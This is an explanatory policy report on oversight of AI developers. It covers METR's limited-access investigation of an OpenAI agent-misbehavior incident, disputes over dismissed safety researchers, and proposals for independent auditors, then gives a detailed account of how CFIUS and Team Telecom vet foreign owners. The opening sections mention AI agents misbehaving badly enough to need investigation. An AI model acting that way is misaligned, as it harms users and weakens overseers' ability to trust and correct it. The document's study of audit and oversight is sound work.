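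The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could resolve questions and limitations in earlier drafts, which suggests it wasn't just trying to finish the investigation quickly. But the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

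OpenAI also had the right to redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This helped readers judge whether the redactions mattered, but they still had to trust METR's judgment of what was important, and OpenAI could have removed much more under the same terms.

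A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious enough incidents.

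METR's terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report* were better in one respect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule for embedded evaluators that would let a developer redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential business information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. OpenAI's terms did not limit redactions in this way.

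### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers

On October 1, five weeks after METR published its report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not publish the details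 or connect the dismissals to METR.

The three gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

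Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. An outsider can't tell without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing them, but its silence leaves its remaining employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator.

That uncertainty is a problem for evaluations whoever is right. Staff interviews are one of the main ways an evaluator working inside a company learns how its safeguards work in practice, and people who fear for their jobs will say less. The three researchers also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Agreeing on a written list of what the company's contact person may share before the evaluation starts would protect both that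 employee and the company's secrets.

### Evaluators the developer does not choose

METR wants a more regular system. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it published a blog post asking developers to log incidents in which their agents misbehave and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work, but its own investigation showed why the terms should be set before an incident happens.

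Brundage and colleagues want to standardize the terms of each audit so that developers can't shop for a favorable auditor. They also propose accrediting auditors, with different tiers and specialties, and creating an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. This overseer would be a nonprofit, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work.

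This would set a minimum standard, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor that meets it. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund while an outside body assigns the auditors. Auditors would then have no need to please a developer to be hired again.

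Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation from inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control and could take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board and eventually to a government body. The developer and the evaluator would still agree on the terms between themselves. To keep evaluators from growing too close to the developer, the authors suggest rotating them or having colleagues who work outside the company review their findings.

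In some older industries, the company doesn't choose its inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners are continuously present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Government inspectors don't need a developer's repeat business, but a developer may not want a government to see everything. A foreign state's institute would raise a separate question about foreign control.

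Having an outside body assign evaluators works only if enough organizations qualify. With only a handful, the body would have little choice, and one conflict of interest could rule out the best candidate. Developers could also fairly object to admitting someone they considered a security risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a procedure that could be adapted. A state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets, but it doesn't run the inspection. Similarly, an AI developer could reject a particular evaluator on stated security grounds, and the outside body would choose the replacement.

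## How CFIUS reviews foreign investors

Neither Anthropic nor the White House has published a procedure for finding out who controls an applicant, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has had one for decades. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, and it now works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other bodies have permanent seats, including the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in US businesses, and some land purchases, solely for their effect on national security. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it.

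### What brings a deal before CFIUS

For most of its history, CFIUS dealt only with investments that gave a foreigner control of a US business. In the online federal regulations (eCFR), *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to decide important matters in an organization. The power may come from votes, board seats, contracts, an informal arrangement with other investors, or any other means. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing a research site, appointing senior managers, setting the rules for unpublished technical information, and hiring or dismissing people with access to sensitive technology.

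The definition has no minimum percentage, and the regulation's own examples show how little the size of a stake can matter:

| Foreign stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and standard protections for small shareholders | No |
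| Five investors with 10 percent each | They financed the purchase together and vote as a block | Yes |
| Five investors with 10 percent each | They have no arrangement to act together | No |

The standard protections are defensive, such as a right to stop the company from selling all its assets.

Congress widened the committee's reach in 2018 because an investor can learn a company's secrets without controlling it. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the change into effect. CFIUS can now review a minority stake of any size in a business that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor at least one of three things (FindLaw reproduces the list): access to material nonpublic technical information; a board seat, observer status or the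 right to nominate someone to the board; or involvement in the company's substantive decisions. Some investors from close allies are exempt from this part of the rules.

The definition of material nonpublic technical information, reproduced on FindLaw, covers two kinds of information. One is "knowledge, know-how, or understanding" of how critical infrastructure works or where it is, including its physical and cyber vulnerabilities. The other is information needed to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. Both kinds must be unavailable to the public, and neither includes a company's financial results.

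In one example from the regulation, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a firm that services the control system of a large oil pipeline, and the terms let the buyer read the system's source code. CFIUS can review that deal. In another, a foreign fund buys 5 percent of a company that is developing a critical technology, and the company promises to tell the fund when it finishes a prototype. That notice contains no technical details, so it doesn't bring the deal under review.

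The list of critical technologies comes mostly from export-control law. It covers weapons, many goods with both civilian and military uses, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens. It also covers emerging technologies that Commerce controls under the 2018 export act, one of the laws the department cited when it restricted Anthropic's models. So when Commerce adds a technology to its lists, CFIUS can gain power over investments in the companies that make it.

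Most filings are voluntary, but filing is mandatory for certain investments in critical technology companies, and when an investor with a substantial foreign government interest takes a substantial stake in a sensitive business. Other investors file because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not reopen the case unless someone lied or seriously broke a condition. If an investor doesn't file, CFIUS can call in the deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out.

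CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed, using tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90 more closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year.

### Tracing the owners

The investor and the US business file together. They can submit either a full notice or a declaration, which is a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 on the short form alone and asked for a full notice in 36.

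A notice must list every company and person in the ownership chain above the buyer, up to whoever has ultimate control, with the percentage each one holds. It must also give personal details of the directors and senior officers along that chain, and of anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the buyer or its ultimate parent. Reviewers can then check these people against intelligence files.

Investment funds are harder to trace. A general partner makes the decisions, but most of the money comes from limited partners, who usually have no say in running the fund. In one of the regulation's examples, a general partner with 2 percent of a partnership controls it alone, and two limited partners with 49 percent each do not control it. If the same limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, they have control too. Reviewers therefore have to read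 the partnership agreement as well as the list of investors.

eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign limited partner sit on a fund's advisory board without bringing the fund's investments under review, if certain conditions are met. An American general partner must run the fund alone, and the foreign partner must have no power over investment decisions, no power to unilaterally dismiss the general partner or set its pay, and no access to material nonpublic technical information. But CFIUS stated in May 2023 guidance that once a fund's deal is under review, it may request information on any foreign limited partner, including passive ones, even if the fund has promised that partner confidentiality.

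CFIUS still depends on applicants to tell the truth. According to its list of penalties, it fined one party $1.25 million in 2024 over a notice and supporting material that contained five serious misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. The foreign buyer had misrepresented where the money for the deal came from. CFIUS rejected the filing, and the parties dropped the deal.

### Intelligence and deadlines

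Once CFIUS accepts a notice, the Director of National Intelligence analyzes any threat the investor poses, normally within 30 days. The director has no vote, which keeps this analysis somewhat separate from the decision on the deal. Meanwhile, the member agencies study the US business. For example, the Defense Department may know that a small supplier makes a missile part that no one else makes, even if the investor does not know this.

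The CFIUS process takes at most 120 days. The first stage, called the review, lasts up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to another 45 days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the case to the president, the president has 15 days to decide.

Many deals take longer because the parties withdraw their notices and file again. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of 207 notices and refiled 51 of them, mostly to get more time to consider the conditions CFIUS wanted. The parties request each withdrawal, but an investor who refuses to do so risks a referral to the president. The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government. The funding gaps that affected 2025 cases stopped it for more than 120 days in total, as long as the whole statutory process.

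### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS can't impose conditions on a deal or recommend blocking it just because the investor is foreign. CFIUS says its risk framework requires credible evidence of a risk and an assessment of three elements. CFIUS also has to find that other laws don't already deal with the problem adequately.

- Threat depends on the foreign person's intent and capability to harm US national security.
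- Vulnerability is how far the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm.
- Consequence is the harm that could reasonably result if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

Suppose a fund in Luxembourg wants to buy 8 percent of Gridwell, an imaginary US company whose software controls high-voltage power lines. The fund would get no veto or board seat, but its engineers could read the source code. This access is enough to bring the deal before CFIUS. The filing shows that the fund's largest investor is a state-owned bank that can dismiss the fund's manager. That state's intelligence services have broken into other countries' power grids.

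The break-ins are evidence of intent and capability, so the threat is high. The manager in Luxembourg may be honest, but the bank could replace the manager with someone who isn't. The vulnerability is also high, because the code would show an attacker which flaws to exploit and utilities are slow to install updates. The consequence of an attack could be a power cut for several million people.

If the largest investor were instead a Dutch teachers' pension fund with no power over the manager, CFIUS would probably clear the deal. The code would be just as revealing and a blackout just as bad, but the threat would be low. If the state bank stayed and the fund gave up its access to the code, the bank's government would be as hostile as before, but the investment would no longer help it attack the grid. The deal would also probably fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

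CFIUS can use conditions to bring about only the second change, because it can't change a foreign government's intentions. A condition must be likely to work, and CFIUS must be able to check and enforce it. If the fund just promised that its engineers would not pass on what they read, that would fail the test, because nobody can check what an engineer tells a former colleague. But if Gridwell kept the code on a separate system and logged everyone who opened it, an auditor could check the log.

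CFIUS's risk matrix applies the three elements to eight kinds of risk, from technology transfer to buildings near military bases. For cybersecurity, the vulnerability may be that the US business protects other sensitive organizations or that its own defenses are weak. A company can use the matrix to anticipate questions before it files, although CFIUS warns that it may decide differently in any given case.

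### Mitigation agreements

The company and the investor usually accept CFIUS's conditions by signing a mitigation agreement with the government. The terms depend on the risk. A company may have to keep certain data in the United States, put sensitive work on a separate network, or get approval before foreign visitors enter a site. It may also have to tell the government before changing suppliers or letting the investor buy more shares. In stricter cases, a proxy agreement or voting trust transfers the foreign owner's voting rights to government-approved US citizens.

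Several people check that the company complies with the agreement. A security officer works inside the company and handles daily questions such as who may open a restricted file. A security director sits on the board and can raise problems that managers would prefer to ignore. The agreement may also require an outside monitor, who watches compliance continuously, and an auditor, who tests it from time to time. The government usually has to approve the people in these roles. Since 2019, the Treasury and at least one other agency have supervised every new agreement. These agencies receive regular reports, visit sites to interview staff, and can inspect records and systems.

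The annual report gives these figures for 2025:

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cases | 347 (140 declarations and 207 notices) |
| Notices that went to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 15 |
| Presidential orders blocking a deal | 2 |
| Agreements and conditions under supervision at year end | 234 |
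| Site visits | 40 |

The 25 notices with mitigation are about 12 percent of all notices, but a deal that the parties withdraw and refile counts as two notices. Without the 37 notices that parties refiled within the year, the share would be about 15 percent. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also warns that the published figures understate the real rates of mitigation and blocking.

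Refiling also distorts the figures by country. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but when CFIUS counted each deal once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada were ahead. Most of the committee's work concerns investors from countries friendly to the United States.

At 40 site visits a year for 234 agreements, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* counts 79 visits the year before, and the long government shutdown in the fall of 2025 may explain part of the drop. Between visits, the agencies depend on what companies, monitors and auditors tell them.

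### Penalties and the T-Mobile case

CFIUS's public list has nine penalties from 2018 to 2024, totaling about $91 million. The 2025 report mentions no fine that year, only two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing. For a minor first offense that causes no harm, CFIUS often just sends a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company if it breaks the rules again. A rule from late 2024 raised the maximum fine for a false statement from $250,000 to $5 million. For a broken agreement, the maximum can reach the value of the deal.

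CFIUS imposed the largest penalty by far, $60 million, on the phone company T-Mobile. Deutsche Telekom of Germany owns most of T-Mobile, so CFIUS reviewed T-Mobile's merger with its US rival Sprint, and T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018. CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to take proper measures against unauthorized access to certain sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021. T-Mobile also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

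T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), it said that the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it reported the matter in a timely way. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but it published too little for an outsider to judge whether the harm was serious.

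The breach came from an ordinary software problem after a merger, and it could have happened at a phone company with no foreign owner. Nobody accused Deutsche Telekom of trying to get the data. CFIUS could still punish T-Mobile because the company had accepted specific duties in return for approval. The separate finding about late reporting is also useful, because the government can enforce a reporting deadline even when the company and the agency disagree about how bad an incident was.

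The $60 million fine was mild, amounting to less than a day's sales for T-Mobile, which had revenue of around $80 billion a year. The publicity may have hurt more. CFIUS broke with its past practice by naming the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). The penalty became public in August 2024, more than three years after the last violation.

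A smaller case is more worrying for anyone who relies on independent directors. A company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders organized the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without a security director and its board's security committee unable to work. The agreement relied on the independent directors to watch the owners, but the owners could still remove them. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the government's consent before a security director leaves. In another 2024 case, the parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed. They agreed to pay $18 million, and the foreign buyer had to give up its stake in the subsidiary.

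### Ralls v. CFIUS

A dispute over four wind farms led to investors having a right to see some of the evidence against them. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace and a bombing range that the US Navy used. Ralls did not file with CFIUS until that summer, after the purchase. The committee then ordered it to stop building, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the companies. The government did not show Ralls the evidence behind either order.

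Section 721 bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a deal. But in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* that it could decide whether the government had followed a fair procedure. Ralls owned the wind farm companies under state law, and the Constitution does not let the government take property without due process. The court held that the government should have told Ralls about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. It rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up these rights by buying the companies before filing with CFIUS.

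The ruling has limits. The government may keep classified evidence secret, so an investor can still lose because of evidence it never sees. The court didn't question whether the wind farms were a danger, and it didn't give them back. The decision also depended on Ralls already owning the property, and it left open what the government owes to someone who only hopes to acquire something. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, and Ralls sold the project.

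Even so, the chance to respond can prevent mistakes. Reviewers may not know, for example, that an investor sold its stake in a Chinese supplier a year earlier.

### The Known Investor Program

Frequent investors have to prove who they are with every deal. In the America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury is designing one called the Known Investor Program, in which investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file.

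The Treasury has been piloting the program since May 2025 with a small group of frequent filers from different countries. It has kept the filers' names confidential. As of September 2026, a Treasury official expected the full program to begin early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

The Treasury proposed rules for the CFIUS Known Investor Program for public comment in February 2026. To qualify, an investor would need to have made three separate filings in three years, received at least one approval, and expect to make another filing within a year, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The criteria are based on the investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS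 Known Investor Program* (2026). They are not formally limited to particular countries.

Investors would have to disclose much more than they do in an ordinary filing. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program* lists what the Treasury wants to know about ties to adversaries:

- investment partners in adversary countries
- the investor's business in those markets
- subsidies from foreign governments, or contracts with them
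- operational links, such as hardware or software that the investor buys from those countries

The last item could apply to an investor with no hostile owner. For example, a European fund with no Chinese shareholders might still use Chinese network equipment in its offices. The Treasury's Federal Register notice makes checking an investor's distance from foreign adversaries a central part of the program.

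In return, reviewers would already know the investor when a deal arrived. CFIUS emphasizes that the program will not change its jurisdiction or its legal process, so the 45-day stages would remain, and membership would not guarantee approval. But reviewers would ask fewer questions, which could let more cases finish in the first stage. Advance screening can cover much of the threat analysis, because the investor is the same in every deal. Reviewers would still have to study each US business, because a hotel chain and a satellite maker present different vulnerabilities even if the same trusted investor buys both.

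The entry rule would exclude newcomers, however safe they are. A Danish pension fund planning its first US investment could have owners who raise no concerns and still not qualify. Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries CFIUS already considers low risk. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* says it is too early to tell how well the program works. The information investors submit will go out of date as their owners, suppliers and partners change, so the Treasury will need a rule on how often they must update it.

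### Secrecy, open-ended conditions and politics

With few exceptions, the law forbids CFIUS from revealing even that a company has filed. Its annual report gives totals without names. The 2025 report has a section on whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy US critical technology companies, but it says only that no meaningful unclassified summary is possible. As a result, new investors can't learn much from earlier decisions, and outsiders can't check whether CFIUS treats similar investors alike.

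Companies give CFIUS trade secrets and plans for unannounced deals, and would file less willingly if these became public. Intelligence agencies also have sources to protect. These are good reasons to keep individual files closed. But CFIUS has published its risk matrix and descriptions of its penalties without apparent harm, and it could also publish anonymized descriptions of its clearances and refusals.

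Investors also complain about conditions with no end date. An agreement may require audits, monitors and government approvals for as long as the investor keeps its stake. In a 2025 memorandum, Trump criticized open-ended mitigation agreements and asked for concrete steps that a company can finish within a set time. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* found fewer mitigation agreements in 2025. It attributed the decline partly to the funding gaps but also considered it consistent with the policy.

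Some risks have an end date, for example when a company has to move a data center away from a naval base. But an owner's influence lasts as long as its stake, so a condition that expired sooner would leave the risk in place. CFIUS does end agreements it no longer needs. It terminated 23 in 2025, roughly one for every ten still in force. Setting a date to reconsider each agreement would address much of the complaint without ending any protection automatically.

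The most serious criticism of CFIUS is that politics decides the biggest cases. The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and so did Joe Biden and Donald Trump during an election year. CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June. By then the companies had signed a security agreement and given the US government a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions. The new terms may have justified a different decision, but both presidents had taken public positions before the committee finished its work.

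From 2016 to 2025, presidents made only nine decisions on 2,263 notices, and they had to announce each one publicly. But this count omits investors who gave up earlier. In 2025 alone, parties abandoned deals in seven notices after CFIUS found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions that they refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, efforts in Congress to change the committee's powers have also generally followed one particular deal that alarmed people. The credible-evidence rule gives officials some protection against political pressure, but courts can't enforce it against a president because the law bars them from reviewing the president's findings.

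## How Team Telecom reviews telecom license applicants

CFIUS reviews investments, and an investor can usually rely on its clearance. But access to an AI model is a continuing permission, and a partner's owners or loyalties can change while it lasts. Phone companies have long needed a similar permission. A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC first asks a committee of security officials for advice.

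The committee's official name begins "Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation", but nearly everyone calls it Team Telecom. It grew out of the FCC's 1997 decision to consult the executive branch about such applicants. The agencies worked informally and without deadlines for 23 years, until President Trump's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) gave them a formal procedure and a timetable.

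### The committee and its deadlines

The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other members. Officials from the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, among others, advise it and can object to a recommendation but can't vote on it. Departments concerned with trade and investment therefore have less influence than they do in CFIUS. The law firm HWG (2020), which has telecom clients, complained that the order would formalize the Justice Department's growing dominance of an increasingly adversarial process.

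A review goes through these steps:

1. The FCC refers the application, and the committee questions the applicant until the chair considers the answers complete.
2. The committee has 120 days for an initial review. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment within the first 30.
3. If standard conditions would not deal with the risk, the committee has another 90 days for a secondary assessment.
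4. The committee tells the FCC that it has no objection, or recommends conditions or a refusal. It needs credible evidence of a risk and a written analysis, much like CFIUS's study of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Before the committee recommends a refusal or unusual conditions, the advisers have 21 days to object. If the members still can't agree, they vote, and the chair breaks a tie. The president then learns the result at least 15 days before the FCC does.

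The FCC makes the final decision. It typically follows Team Telecom's advice, according to Chan (2021) in *CFIUS, Team Telecom and China*. Chan now directs the FCC's national security council.

### Differences from CFIUS

The same deal can need approval from both bodies, which decide independently.

| | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An investment | A license to operate, or the transfer of one |
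| Filing | Mostly voluntary | Required, and the FCC waits for the committee's advice |
| Usual time limits | 45 days, then another 45 | 120 days, then another 90 |
| Risks that conditions can cover | Those the investment creates | Also those that existed before |
| After approval | Safe harbor in most cases | The committee can reopen the case |
| Published reasons | Almost none | A full FCC decision after a contested refusal, with redactions |

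Under the order, the members can decide by majority vote to review an existing license. They can then recommend new conditions or revocation, even if they had no objection when the FCC granted the license. The Justice Department's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States* confirms that this power covers licenses granted before the order.

The power to reopen a case makes a license less secure for investors, but it lets officials respond when circumstances change. For example, several Chinese state-owned carriers got their US licenses in the 2000s, before China passed a 2017 law requiring its citizens and organizations to help its intelligence services.

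The applicant also has a heavier burden than an investor under CFIUS review, because it has to show that its license would serve the public interest. The FCC presumes that a new competitor is good for the market, but it makes no such presumption about national security.

### What applicants have to disclose

An applicant for an international license must name every person or company that owns at least 10 percent of its equity, directly or indirectly. It also has to disclose any directors it shares with a foreign carrier. If a foreign owner holds 10 percent or more, the application usually goes to Team Telecom.

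The committee used to send its first questions only after the FCC had referred a case. In 2021 the FCC adopted standard questions, which applicants now answer directly to the committee when they file or earlier. FCC rules group the information into five categories:

| Category | What it helps reviewers find out |
|---|---|
| Corporate structure and shareholders | Who owns the company, and who its officers and directors are |
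| Relationships with foreign entities | Which governments, affiliates or partners could influence it |
| Financial condition | Whether it depends on a lender or backer who could put pressure on it |
| Compliance with the law | Whether it has broken rules or promises before |
| Business and operations | What it will sell, what equipment it will use, where it keeps records and who can reach them |

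The last category often takes the most work, because a company whose shareholders raise no concerns can still let an engineer abroad log in to its network. In a recent case, the committee asked how much access the owners had to company records and systems, how many foreign individuals could reach US data and equipment, and where those individuals were.

Reviewers also ask about wiretaps. US phone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered surveillance, so someone inside the company might learn whom investigators are listening to. This is one reason the Justice Department has a leading role.

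An applicant that doesn't answer may never get a full review. The FCC referred Smarteletec's application to the committee in September 2023. About ten weeks later, the committee recommended dismissing it because the answers were incomplete, according to the FCC (2026). A company can apply again after this kind of dismissal.

### Counting indirect owners

Foreign investors often own a US license holder through a chain of other companies. For wireless and broadcast licenses, a company needs the FCC's approval before foreigners hold more than 25 percent of the equity or the votes in its controlling US parent. The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) gives one method for calculating equity and another for votes.

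The FCC calculates an indirect owner's equity interest by multiplying the ownership percentages along the chain. It calculates voting interests the same way, except that it counts a link as 100 percent if the link is at least 50 percent or gives actual control.

Suppose a foreign fund owns 40 percent of Alder, an imaginary US company, but does not control it. Alder owns 60 percent of Birch, and Birch owns 80 percent of Cedar, the US parent of a wireless carrier. Each company has one class of shares, so each owner's share of the votes equals its share of the equity.

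| Link | Percentage held | Fund's equity so far | Fund's votes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund in Alder | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Alder in Birch | 60 | 40% × 60% = 24% | 40% × 100% = 40% |
| Birch in Cedar | 80 | 24% × 80% = 19.2% | 40% × 100% = 40% |

The fund would receive less than a fifth of Cedar's profits, which is below the limit, but it would count as having 40 percent of the votes, so the carrier has to ask for approval. The two figures differ because an owner's share of the profits shrinks at each step down the chain, while a majority shareholder can usually decide how a company votes all its shares in the next company. If the fund raised its stake in Alder to 51 percent, its share of Cedar's profits would be only about 24.5 percent, but it would count as having all of the votes.

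If Alder owned 45 percent of Birch instead of 60, someone would have to find out who really controlled Birch before calculating the fund's votes in Cedar. If another shareholder controlled Birch, the fund's votes would be 40% × 45% × 100%, or 18 percent, and the carrier would not need approval. If the other 55 percent belonged to thousands of small investors and Alder ran Birch in practice, the fund's votes would again be 40 percent. The FCC's *Citizenship and filing requirements under section 310(b) of the Communications Act* defines control as "actual working control in whatever manner exercised".

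Partnerships have their own rule, under which an investor's share of the votes depends on the partnership agreement. Suppose a partnership holds 30 percent of the votes in Cedar, and a foreign investor put up 10 percent of the partnership's money. The investor counts as having 3 percent of Cedar's votes if the agreement keeps that investor out of the business in the way FCC rules require, and the whole 30 percent if it doesn't.

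Going over 25 percent does not disqualify a company. It means that the FCC has to look at the foreign owners and approve them.

### Letters of assurance and national security agreements

Team Telecom usually records its conditions in one of two kinds of document. A letter of assurance is a fairly short letter in which the company might promise the agencies that it will protect US customer records, name a US contact for legal requests and report changes in its ownership. A national security agreement is a longer contract that both sides sign, and the agencies use it for riskier projects such as undersea cables. The FCC makes the license conditional on the company keeping its promises in either document, so a company that breaks them can lose the license.

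A cable partly owned by Google shows what an agreement can contain. Google, Facebook and a Hong Kong company planned to connect the United States to Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. In April 2020 the FCC let Google operate only the part between the United States and Taiwan, for six months. In a provisional agreement, Google accepted these terms, among others:

- to report security breaches
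- to allow audits and site visits
- to list everyone who physically accessed the Taiwan segment
- to look for connection points in other Asian countries, such as Indonesia and Vietnam

Two months later Team Telecom recommended approving the Taiwan and Philippines branches and refusing the link to Hong Kong. Google and Facebook applied again without Hong Kong or their partner there. Removing the link let most of the project go ahead, and it was safer than any promise the companies could make about the link, because no audit in the United States could stop Hong Kong authorities from reading traffic that landed in their territory.

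Plotinsky (2023), in *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases*, wrote that relatively few applicants get through review without accepting conditions, whereas CFIUS imposed conditions on 11 percent of its full notices in 2021. Plotinsky had run the Justice Department office that handles both kinds of review and had helped draft the 2020 order, but by 2023 represented companies that go through these reviews. Even the "standard" conditions can be expensive. They may require a company to screen every non-US citizen with access to its network, or to keep out certain Chinese equipment. A company with a Danish investor might have to do both, although neither condition relates to Denmark.

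The committee has to monitor compliance with the license conditions, and its members report serious breaches to it. If a company doesn't fix a breach, the committee can recommend that the FCC add conditions or revoke the license. The FCC can also impose fines. But under the order, the committee must choose monitoring methods that do not "unduly constrain" its resources, so officials can't be expected to watch every company closely. The committee reports to the president every year, but the order doesn't require it to report to the public.

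### The China Mobile refusal

China Mobile's US subsidiary applied for an international license in 2011. Team Telecom took seven years to recommend refusal, and the FCC voted unanimously to refuse the license in May 2019. The FCC had never before refused an international license on Team Telecom's recommendation.

The committee relied on government documents, criminal prosecutions and classified intelligence about Chinese hacking and economic espionage. It argued that the Chinese state owned China Mobile and could order it to hand over information or help with an attack. The FCC added that Chinese law would require the company to comply with such orders no matter who owned it.

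China Mobile replied that it had not carried out any of the hostile acts the committee described. This was a fair point about the evidence, which mostly concerned the Chinese government's behavior. But the committee did not need to show that China Mobile had done anything wrong, because it was assessing what the company could be made to do.

It also rejected granting the license with conditions, because China Mobile would still own the network and run the equipment, and the Chinese government could tell the company to break any agreement it signed. This argument rules out conditions that depend on the company's obedience, but it is weaker against physical limits that outsiders can check, such as not building a link.

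### The China Telecom revocation

In April 2020, days after the president signed the order, the executive branch recommended revoking the existing licenses of China Telecom's US subsidiary. It was the first such recommendation, and the agencies made it under the old informal procedure.

The case against China Telecom included much of the same evidence about state ownership, Chinese law and espionage, but officials also had years of experience with this company. They believed it had made inaccurate statements about its cybersecurity to the government and its customers, and had apparently failed to comply with cybersecurity and privacy laws. Its equipment at many points in the US network could let it misroute or disrupt American traffic. It also managed networks and data centers for customers, which gave it access to their data.

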